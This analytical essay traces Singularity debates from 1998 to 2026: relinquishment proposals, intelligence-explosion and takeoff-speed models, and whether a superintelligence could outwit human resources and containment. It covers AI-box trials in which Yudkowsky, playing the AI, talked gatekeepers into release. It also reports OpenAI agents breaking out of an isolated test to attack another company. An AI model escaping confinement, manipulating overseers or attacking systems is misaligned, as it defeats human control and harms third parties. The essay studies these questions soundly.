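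None of this contradicts Vinge's 1993 argument that the Singularity will happen if it can. In these scenarios it can't, at least for a long time, because the technology or the economy fails. He didn't include a scenario in which governments agree to stop and succeed. Even the Golden Age may only postpone the Singularity, since he thought it reasonable that the species would eventually become "something greater", perhaps in 20,000 or 50,000 years. With delays that long, it matters little in practice whether superintelligence is delayed or prevented.

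### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

The best-known proposal to stop on purpose came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy gave a short version as a talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. Wired (2000) published the long version, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in April. Joy had helped design several microprocessors and had worked on ideas that became the programming language Java. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of the day, and wrote that he might be helping to build the technology that would replace the human species.

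Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought the shield might itself attack the biosphere. He also did not think people could escape into space, since their problems might follow them. The only option he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

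He drew his evidence from the history of weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, after realising that terrorists and hostile states could easily copy whatever it developed. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. His nuclear examples were less encouraging. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat removed its original purpose. In 1946 the United States submitted the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency, to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949.

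Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce than nuclear arms control. Governments had separated military from commercial nuclear work fairly well, and could detect tests by their radioactivity. But companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and ideas, unlike uranium, "don't need to be mined and refined" and can be copied freely. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in cyberspace as well as in laboratories. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and to report violations even when it hurt their careers. He expected strong resistance from people who cared about privacy and from companies with secrets to protect, and he had no detailed answer to it.

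More replied within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw practically no chance of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on AI. If responsible developers stopped, he argued, only irresponsible ones would have the technology. He wanted open societies to develop it faster and to work on defences, including defences against runaway AI.

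Max More accepted narrower restrictions, such as Drexler's suggestion of nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient rare in nature. But he expected only cautious developers to follow such rules.

His ethical objection was that relinquishment would leave billions of people to suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress too. Joy could have answered the practical objections by proposing a better inspection scheme, but the ethical objection would apply however well inspections worked.

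### What arms control achieved

More was right that nuclear weapons had spread. Sandberg used the same example in 1998, writing that the United States "could not enforce worldwide control" over them even with a head start, but he added that the nuclear powers had eventually managed to discourage others. Sandberg's account seems closer to the truth, since nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, and many others could have built them and haven't. This is a failure on Yudkowsky's definition, because the weapons exist, but it's a considerable success compared with what would have happened without treaties, inspections and alliances.

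The record for biological weapons is worse than Joy's account suggests. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, as Vinge would have predicted. The American decision to stop was easier because the country already had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones for deterrence. Countries find it much easier to give up a weapon that brings them little advantage, and few people think advanced AI fits that description.

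Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is closer to AI in one respect, because the people who stopped were researchers doing useful work. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The field was small, its members knew one another, and a few public agencies paid for much of the research. But the researchers had agreed to pause only for months while they worked out the risks, so the episode is weak evidence that people could give up a profitable technology for good.

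How easily anyone could stop AI from being built depends a good deal on what building it requires. Joy and Yudkowsky both wrote when it seemed plausible that the hard part was an idea, which a few people could write down and email. Companies have since built the most capable AI systems in enormous data centres, with specialised chips that very few factories can make. Inspectors can find buildings of that size and governments can control chip sales, so in this respect AI has become more like uranium than Joy expected.

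A worldwide ban on large training runs looks technically possible for now, but it would be difficult to maintain for decades. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that does harmless work, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it. As researchers find more efficient methods, less hardware may be enough, so a limit on computing power that works today might have to become stricter every few years.

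### From evading bans to demanding one

Yudkowsky still doubted that laws could delay AI for long, well after he had stopped planning to evade them. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as King of the World. Yudkowsky said the "obvious" choice was a Manhattan Project on an island, where well-paid researchers could work on AI without publishing results that might bring the end of the world closer. They would still face an unknown deadline. Unless he had magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime", he couldn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

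By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. His essay for Time magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, also urged governments to track the sale of AI chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, again called for an enforced international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

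This reverses his view of 1998, when he thought that any attempt at prevention would make extinction more likely. He still did not believe that a local barrier would be enough. He allowed no exceptions in 2023 because work forbidden in one place can continue in another, which is also why he had once planned to move his project to Australia. But he now thought that governments should try to stop the work everywhere, even at the risk of war. In the 2016 interview he had already allowed for this, since he expressed doubt only about laws that a ruler could "reasonably" decree.

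The restraints of 2026 are much weaker than that. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, a policy that applies Vinge's argument. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, and within a week Google announced a new frontier model.

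Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, described by the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but they have not agreed to stop building it.

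## Whether there would be time to intervene

Even if nobody can keep every laboratory from starting a seed AI, people might still switch one off before it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky thought the last stage could take a fraction of a second, which would leave them no time to do so. He explained this most fully in "Singularity Analysis", his 1998 reply to More and the other sceptics in Hanson's discussion.

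### Yudkowsky's feedback model

Yudkowsky described a seed AI by three quantities. Power is the raw speed of the computers it runs on. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence includes the ability to improve the program's own code, which closes the loop:

1. The AI uses its intelligence to rewrite its code.
2. The new code is more efficient, so the same computers now produce more intelligence.
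3. With more intelligence, the AI finds improvements it missed before and rewrites its code again.

The AI's computing power hardly changes at first, because it has only the computers it can reach (at most the whole Internet) and people take months to build faster ones. Its early trajectory therefore depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence produces, and how much intelligence that efficiency produces in turn. If the gains shrink quickly, the AI stalls, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another large enough to keep the process going, the AI has passed the "Transcend Point". An AI that went on to design better chips, or to make them with nanotechnology, would also increase its computing power, a stage he called the "Singularity Point". He left open whether the process would then continue forever or stop somewhere far above human intelligence.

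He expected an AI to hit a bottleneck before it understood its own architecture. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program itself for new subjects. Once an AI got past the bottleneck, he expected a sharp "snap" from below human intelligence to far above it. He attached "no great force" to his claim that this was the last bottleneck, and called it "just a guess".

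A sudden jump in intelligence may be more likely if the programmers are inefficient. Suppose their first crude AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to reach human-level ability. If it then learns to use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, it will need only 1 per cent of the machine to match its old intelligence, and it can use the other 99 per cent to become more intelligent. But if the programmers are good enough to get human-level ability from a tenth of a brain's power, the AI has no such reserve and might stay at human level for years.

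More had doubted a quick jump, pointing out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to redesign themselves. Yudkowsky conceded that More "could be right" but answered that people can't rewrite their own neurons, so their failure is weak evidence about a program that can rewrite its own code. He said he didn't know whether he could become superintelligent himself if he were able to rewrite his neurons but had only the resources of his own brain.

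### The size of a jump and its speed

Yudkowsky put no numbers on the loop, but a simple series shows how it behaves. Suppose an AI starts with 100 points of ability, the first round of improvement adds 10, and every later round adds r times as much as the round before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20 points. If r is 0.9, they add up to 100. The total is the first gain divided by 1 − r as long as r stays fixed below 1, but it has no limit if r is fixed at 1 or above.

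| r | Total after 50 rounds, in multiples of the first gain | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1,164 | no limit |

Small differences in r matter greatly when r is close to 1. At 0.95 the eventual total is 20 times the first gain, and at 0.99 it is 100 times. Someone who could measure r only to the nearest tenth could not tell a modest improvement from an unlimited one.

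These figures don't include how long each round takes. If r is 0.9 and each round lasts an hour, the AI gets nine-tenths of its total gain within a day. It nearly doubles its ability while its programmers are at home, and then more or less stops improving. If r is 1.1 and each round lasts three months, the AI needs about 22 months to double its ability, although its growth never levels off. In these examples, people have more time to intervene in the unlimited process than in the limited one. Yudkowsky's Transcend Point is a claim about r, and it supports his prediction about speed only if the rounds are also short.

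A fixed r is also a simplification. If the gains are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each round yields less than the last, but the total still grows without limit. It takes more than twelve thousand rounds to pass 10.

### Hanson's list of ideas

Hanson objected that whoever improves a system tries the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so a student doesn't become more productive at an ever faster rate. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades, but the engineers' design problems had also been getting harder, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, hadn't sped up.

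He also distinguished a higher level of output from a faster rate of growth. For example, an economy of 100 that grows by 3 per cent a year will reach 134 after ten years. If faster thinking makes it 10 per cent more productive once, it will reach 148 and still be growing by 3 per cent a year. If faster thinking doubles the growth rate instead, the economy will reach 179 and the gap will keep widening. Hanson saw no reason to expect faster growth just because calculations had become quicker.

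Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list through most of September 1998. Hanson wrote on 10 September that if AI research consisted of half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on a page and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good as the experts. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that progress must depend on many small insights. He added that Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO. Yudkowsky replied by citing new research by a biologist named Orr, who had challenged the theory that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. The next day Yudkowsky conceded that if there were no big wins in intelligence, the flaw would probably count against any version of the Singularity.

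On 25 September, Hanson expressed his objection as a model. At each moment, the AI has a list of ideas for improving itself. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it has already used its best ideas, so it must test more to find one that works, and each takes more effort. Hanson asked, "So why should AI abilities get better faster than the problems get harder?"

Yudkowsky was delighted with the question and compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow a little longer with each rung it reaches. If it can't reach the next rung in its first few tries, it probably never will without a boost from a programmer. Otherwise it climbs to the top. He expected any given version of an AI either to achieve everything it could within a few hours or to get stuck on a task that would take centuries. He thought human science progresses steadily because it mixes a few geniuses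 with many ordinary researchers. An AI, in his view, would be like a society made up entirely of Newtons, which would make no progress towards modern physics until all its members became Einsteins at once.

On this account, people would have many chances to intervene, but only before the run that succeeds. After each failed run, the programmers can again do as they like with the AI. But they can't tell beforehand which run will succeed, and a long series of failures would give them little reason to worry about the next one.

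Hanson thought his argument applied to the ladder too, since programmers also try their best ideas for new architectures first. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that becomes more intelligent can write a new list of ideas, while an AI that can't has reached a bottleneck. Hanson granted this, but noted that people also add to their lists as they learn, and said that similar feedback in other fields had rarely made growth faster than exponential. "Of course there is always a 'potential' for it", he wrote, and asked for an argument that AI would be different.

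Yudkowsky's last answer, in a message he reposted on 1 October, was a mathematical claim that if the rate of improvement depends on the current level in any reasonable way, the resulting curve is either flat or sharp. This is not true in general. If the rate of improvement equals the square root of the current level, an AI that starts at 1 reaches 36 after ten units of time and 121 after twenty. It never stops improving and never explodes, though its percentage growth keeps slowing. He also proposed an equation that does reach infinity in finite time, and called it "more realistic" without giving evidence. Hanson's question remained open because mathematics alone can't determine which equation describes AI.

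### Waiting for experiments

Hanson also examined the calculation of ever-quicker doublings from "Staring into the Singularity". In the posts he selected from the discussion with Finney and colleagues, he noted that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the time chips took to double in performance had not changed in step with it. He didn't expect that time to halve if companies hired twice as many chip researchers the following year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this loop to continue, but saw no reason for it to become explosive.

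In the same reply, Yudkowsky thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the support of a Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". Whether there would be time to intervene depends on where in that range it fell, since a government could notice, debate and act within a year but not within an hour.

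More argued that fast thinking would shorten each round only so far, because even someone who thinks very fast would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and depend on slower people and institutions. Suppose a round of research takes twelve weeks, three of which go to experiments that nobody can speed up. A researcher who thinks a million times faster still needs those three weeks, so the work goes only four times as fast. To go faster, the researcher would have to do without some of the experiments.

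Yudkowsky replied to More that a human-level AI would not really be human-level. If Garry Kasparov had Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat him, inside his head, he could consider a million moves in an instant and still think like Kasparov. A programming AI might perceive code as directly as people see shapes, and make almost no errors. This is a good reason to expect fast programming, but it doesn't address the time that experiments take. In 1998 Yudkowsky could reasonably ignore that problem, because he imagined a program that improved itself by editing its own source code and could test each change immediately. More's objection is stronger now, because developers build AI by training large neural networks, often for weeks or months, and they usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works.

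### From the 2008 debate to Christiano

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. One of Yudkowsky's comparisons was with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Fermi could stop it easily because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent, emerge seconds late. If all of them had emerged at once, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction in roughly a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depends on the length of each generation as well as the multiplication factor, and operators can control a reaction with a factor above 1 if the generations are long enough.

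Yudkowsky repeated his 1998 claim about flat and sharp curves, arguing that self-improvement would almost certainly either peter out or explode, since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The argument has the same weakness as before. Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a counterexample. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set up a laboratory in the 1960s to build tools that would help its own staff build better tools. His group was very inventive but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry.

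In an article that year on the economics of the Singularity, Hanson suggested that if the next economic revolution resembled the arrival of farming and industry, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling every week to month. But he doubted that a single project could do this by itself while everyone else stood still. The title of one of his last posts in the debate, "What Core Argument?", is more or less the question he had asked in September 1998.

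Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the argument more carefully. He asked what return an AI gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and proposed that each side draw up explicit return-on-investment curves and say which ones it thought history had ruled out. He discussed evidence from Moore's law, chess programs and human evolution, but the same facts often supported either side. Chess programs, for example, gained a fairly constant number of rating points for each doubling of computing power. One person may call this a steady return and another a sharply diminishing one, since each extra point requires more computing power than the last.

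He relied heavily on evidence from evolution. Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains in a few million years, so natural selection must have kept favoring larger brains despite their drawbacks. Since the resulting difference in ability is enormous, he thought the returns to better minds probably don't fall off quickly around human level.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, disputed this in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, so they were far worse at science than they might have been, and a small change in what evolution favoured could make a large difference. AI companies, by contrast, try hard to make every model useful. He concluded that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, people will already be using one that is mediocre at it. In terms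 of the series, r would climb gradually through 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead of jumping past 1.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Governments would see this coming and have years to react instead of hours. But ability can rise steeply even when r rises gradually. The eventual total doubles when r goes from 0.8 to 0.9, and doubles again when r reaches 0.95, so people may get used to small improvements and then meet a much larger one.

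### Economic models of 2025 and 2026

Economists have since supplied something like the curves Yudkowsky asked for. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This strongly supports Hanson's claim about easy improvements. This finding is about ordinary industries, though, where researchers don't get better with every product they make.

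In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled AI taking over AI research completely while the supply of computers stayed fixed. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to study whether the need to run experiments would slow such a process. More research labour could make up for a shortage of computers in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The available data therefore support opposite answers to More's objection, depending on the version of the model.

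Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added the rest of the economy, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, they got a singularity within six years, which is a long time compared with Yudkowsky's fraction of a second.

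*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test so far. It defines algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of given ability. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. The paper then examines how much faster efficiency improves when it is already 1 per cent higher, with the number of researchers and computers held constant. If it improves more than 1 per cent faster, progress accelerates without outside help.

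The answer is the sum of two effects. Earlier progress makes further progress harder or easier, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Suppose the effect of earlier progress is 0.5 per cent, which means that ideas are getting harder to find. If AI's help adds 0.3, the total is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If it adds 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. These invented figures show why Good was wrong to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that designs better machines. Cunningham and colleagues also make this point.

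This is a stricter test than whether r exceeds 1. An AI that starts at 100 points, gains 10 in the first round and has an r of 1.1 improves by 10 per cent every round. If each round takes equally long, its growth rate never rises, so it doesn't count as accelerating. It would accelerate in this sense only if r rose or the rounds got shorter.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the index, reports that the best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024. A year's progress at that rate would multiply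 research productivity by about 3.6 if each point added 9 per cent, and by about 8 if each added 15 per cent. So even a loop too weak to sustain itself can greatly speed up research, as long as companies keep buying more computers.

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the return has been increasing lately. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, described the calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a reproduction number much like r. In that model, a system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, so observers can't infer the number from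 the speed of recent progress.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects the self-improvement loop to weaken as it grows. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that companies will get more repetition and waste as they add agents and computers, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. Hanson raised the same objection, but Lambert blames friction in large projects as well as the difficulty of the problems. His forecast doesn't include an estimate comparable to the 9 per cent.

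### What developers have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help.

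These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code but the programmers spend most of their time deciding what to test and waiting for results, the company may speed up only slightly. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much work Claude leads. The 9 per cent estimate also depends on engineers' reports, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how much the tools help.

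Independent evidence suggests that judgement is still a bottleneck. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how common such failures are.

Measurements of the models themselves show fast progress, but no clear acceleration within the past year. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about the same rate of increase as since 2024. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above sixteen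 hours, which the best models have already reached, so it can't say whether the trend has sped up again.

Everything beyond this is extrapolation. Anthropic expects that in 2027 models will handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend continues, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither the forecast nor the goal indicates what r will be once people no longer do the research.

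Developers know more about the length of a round. As long as an AI can improve substantially only when its developer trains a new model, each round takes weeks or months, and somebody has to pay for it and start it. That leaves time to intervene even if r is above 1. There would be much less time if an AI found a way to improve itself without a long training run, as Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to do.

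## Whether greater intelligence defeats greater resources

Having time to intervene helps only if the people who intervene can win. A government that notices a dangerous AI a month in advance has soldiers, money and power stations, while the AI has some computers. The resistance claim requires that a sufficiently intelligent mind would win despite having fewer resources.

Brown had stated this as a rule in his sixth condition: the slower side needs an advantage in resources that grows exponentially with the gap between the two sides. He accepted that "slow, stupid beings with greater resources" can sometimes win, but thought that past some point the superior mind would outmanoeuvre them so completely that "there will never even be a fight".

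### An exponential without a number

Brown's condition amounts to a short formula, R = bᵍ. Here g is the gap between the two minds, R is how many times more resources the slower side needs for an even chance, and b is the factor by which R grows with each extra unit of the gap. Suppose people start with a million times the AI's resources:

| b | Advantage needed at a gap of 10 | Gap at which a million-fold advantage gives only an even chance |
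|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 times | 1,388 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 times | 145 |
| 2 | 1,024 times | 20 |
| 10 | 10 billion times | 6 |

If the resources people need to match an AI multiply by b for each unit of its lead in intelligence, the growth is exponential whether b is 10 or 1.01. At 10, people will probably lose to an AI that is seven units ahead, but at 1.01 they need less than three times its resources to match one that is a hundred units ahead. Brown gave no value for b, and nobody has measured one.

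He had no unit for the gap either. He wrote of an effective IQ thousands of times the human average, but IQ tests rank people against other people, so the number has no clear meaning. Speed is easier to measure, but the result depends on the scale used. If each unit is a doubling of speed and b is 2, a mind about a thousand times as fast as a human is ten units ahead, and its opponents need about a thousand times its resources. The resources needed grow exponentially with the number of doublings, but only in proportion to speed itself.

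During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a different formula for military strength. In his formula, when soldiers on both sides can aim at one another, an army's strength depends on the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number. An army ten times as large can therefore match one whose soldiers are a hundred times as effective. Brown could answer that Lanchester assumes a battle, and that a superior mind would avoid one. That argument is the more persuasive part of his claim, since intelligence probably helps most in deciding whether and when to fight, but it doesn't depend on an exponential relationship.

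Brown was also unsure that a large gap would open. In September 1999, he wrote that if intelligence turned out to need data structures opaque to humans, AI would advance slowly and enhanced humans would have "a good shot at staying in charge". He was right about the opacity, because developers understand little of what happens inside large neural networks, but AI has not advanced slowly.

### Sandberg's objections

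Sandberg had criticized the premise before Brown stated it as a condition. On 6 January, Brown described an AI that becomes superintelligent within days and equips itself with nanotechnology a few hours later. Sandberg replied the same day that this sounded like "a Hollywood meme". He pointed out that the story treats intelligence as completely general, so that a mind good at designing AI is also good at fooling people.

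Brown conceded part of this. He said his own abilities were too uneven for him to believe that intelligence is entirely general, and that an AI only somewhat above human level might be no better than average at some tasks. But he expected a true superintelligence to invent any skill it lacked. Sandberg answered on 7 January that Brown was "assuming what you want to prove", that the AI could grow into something unstoppable. Brown posted his six conditions about two hours later. They don't answer Sandberg's objection, because in the sixth Brown again assumed that a general advantage in intelligence gives an advantage in whatever the contest requires.

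Yudkowsky, who had joined the thread by then, asked how long a modern person sent back a hundred thousand years would need to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. He concluded that skill is "a poor substitute for smartness". Sandberg (1999) argued the reverse. He doubted that he could build waterwheels, steam engines and batteries from memory, and pointed out that any success would come from what he already knew, not genius. He proposed leaving Yudkowsky on an island with a stupid survivalist to see who found more food. He also asked how an AI with only a database of common sense, and no experience of having a body, would design a good robot.

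That last question matters somewhat less now, because companies train language models on an enormous amount of engineering writing. A future superintelligence would probably start with more book knowledge than any engineer. But Sandberg's distinction between knowing and doing still holds for skills that people learn by handling materials and rarely write down.

Sandberg had another objection, which doesn't depend on what the AI knows. A burglar is more intelligent than a watchdog but still has trouble getting past it. Sandberg thought that fairly simple programs could guard a computer system in the same way, because the intruder wouldn't know how they worked and the defenders could cut the network connection. Yudkowsky bet that a guard would have to be smarter than whatever it guarded, and cited the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether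 it will ever finish. But a guard can switch an AI off after ten minutes without predicting what it will do. This works only if the guard's owner wants the guard to stay on, and Brown had already predicted that the average researcher would not shut the AI down.

SL4 subscribers argued at length about whether people could safely confine a superintelligence. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI in two informal trials and persuaded both volunteers to release him. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

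Sandberg, More and Yudkowsky were still arguing about defences in January 2026, when they met online with the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky's opponents preferred several imperfect layers of protection to his demand for perfect safety. If five layers each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 100,000 gets through. This works well against accidents, but an intelligent opponent looks for an approach that gets through all five layers. The layers then no longer fail independently, and the calculation becomes less reliable as the opponent becomes more capable.

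The two sides also disagreed about who the opponents would be. Yudkowsky compared the first self-improving AI to the first crystal in a supersaturated solution, which uses up the dissolved material before another can form. Sandberg replied that in a solution full of small crystals, none can grow. He expected AIs to improve at universities, companies and government projects around the world. In that case, g in Brown's formula would be the gap between the leading AI and the next best one, which could be small even when both are far ahead of unaided humans. People would be safer only if some of those other AIs were on their side.

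### Dependence on everyone else

Contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion had already given reasons why a superior mind might be unable to use its advantage. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction author, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In physics, a quantity that an equation sends to infinity often stays finite once the equation includes friction. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, that power supplies fail, and that anyone who leaves ordinary humanity behind must still protect their necessities against the people they left. He thought commanding physical power would "again depend upon interfacing with the rest of us".

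Benford was right that nothing would become infinite, but something finite could still defeat people. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square becomes infinite after one unit of time. Subtracting a thousandth of its cube from the growth rate makes it level off, but at 1,000 times its starting value. Nielsen made a similar complaint on the list on 7 September 1998, asking what would happen if a superintelligence could get round all the resistive terms, or if the interruptions were only temporary. Vinge agreed with Benford about infinity, but thought that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and would depend little on those who stayed behind.

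More's version was economic. He wrote that "the speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" would limit what a superintelligence could change, because it would need money and the cooperation of humans, companies and other machines. He didn't think one superintelligence, or a few, would make much difference. He allowed an exception if full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came first. This exception covers most of the cases that worried people, since a superintelligence with its own robots could get things done without hiring anyone.

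In August 1999, More added that omnipotence is a fantasy that belongs in religion, and that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings" should benefit from exchange. Den Otter couldn't imagine why something able to expand its own mind and body at will would need peers. Economists have a standard answer, the law of comparative advantage, which Sandberg also cited in 1998. Suppose an AI can design 1,000 components or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can do one of either. The AI therefore gives up ten components for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five components for a repair, both gain, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

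The law of comparative advantage shows that trade beats working alone, but not that the person earns enough to live on, or that the AI gains more from trade than from taking the person's land and electricity to run more machines. After tractors arrived, horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at some jobs, but farmers stopped feeding most of them anyway. More's argument therefore depends on property rights that the AI can't ignore, which is the point in dispute.

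### Sandberg's conditions for a dominant technology

Sandberg asked in his own 1998 comment what it would take for a technology to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He set these conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing the same thing or a competitor to it.
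- The owner can detect such attempts.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it for dominance, even if desperate groups might retaliate irrationally.

Sandberg's example of failure was the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with one from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first, knew little about the Soviet programme and was unwilling to start a war to stop it. It learned of the first Soviet test from radioactive air samples collected afterwards. Sandberg expected superintelligence to fail in a similar way, because there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes.

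The comparison is weaker than it looks because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could help its owner search for rivals, plan against them and invent countermeasures. It might therefore meet the condition about detection by itself. The condition about willingness is harder to judge, because an AI might lack the moral scruples, allies and voters that American leaders had.

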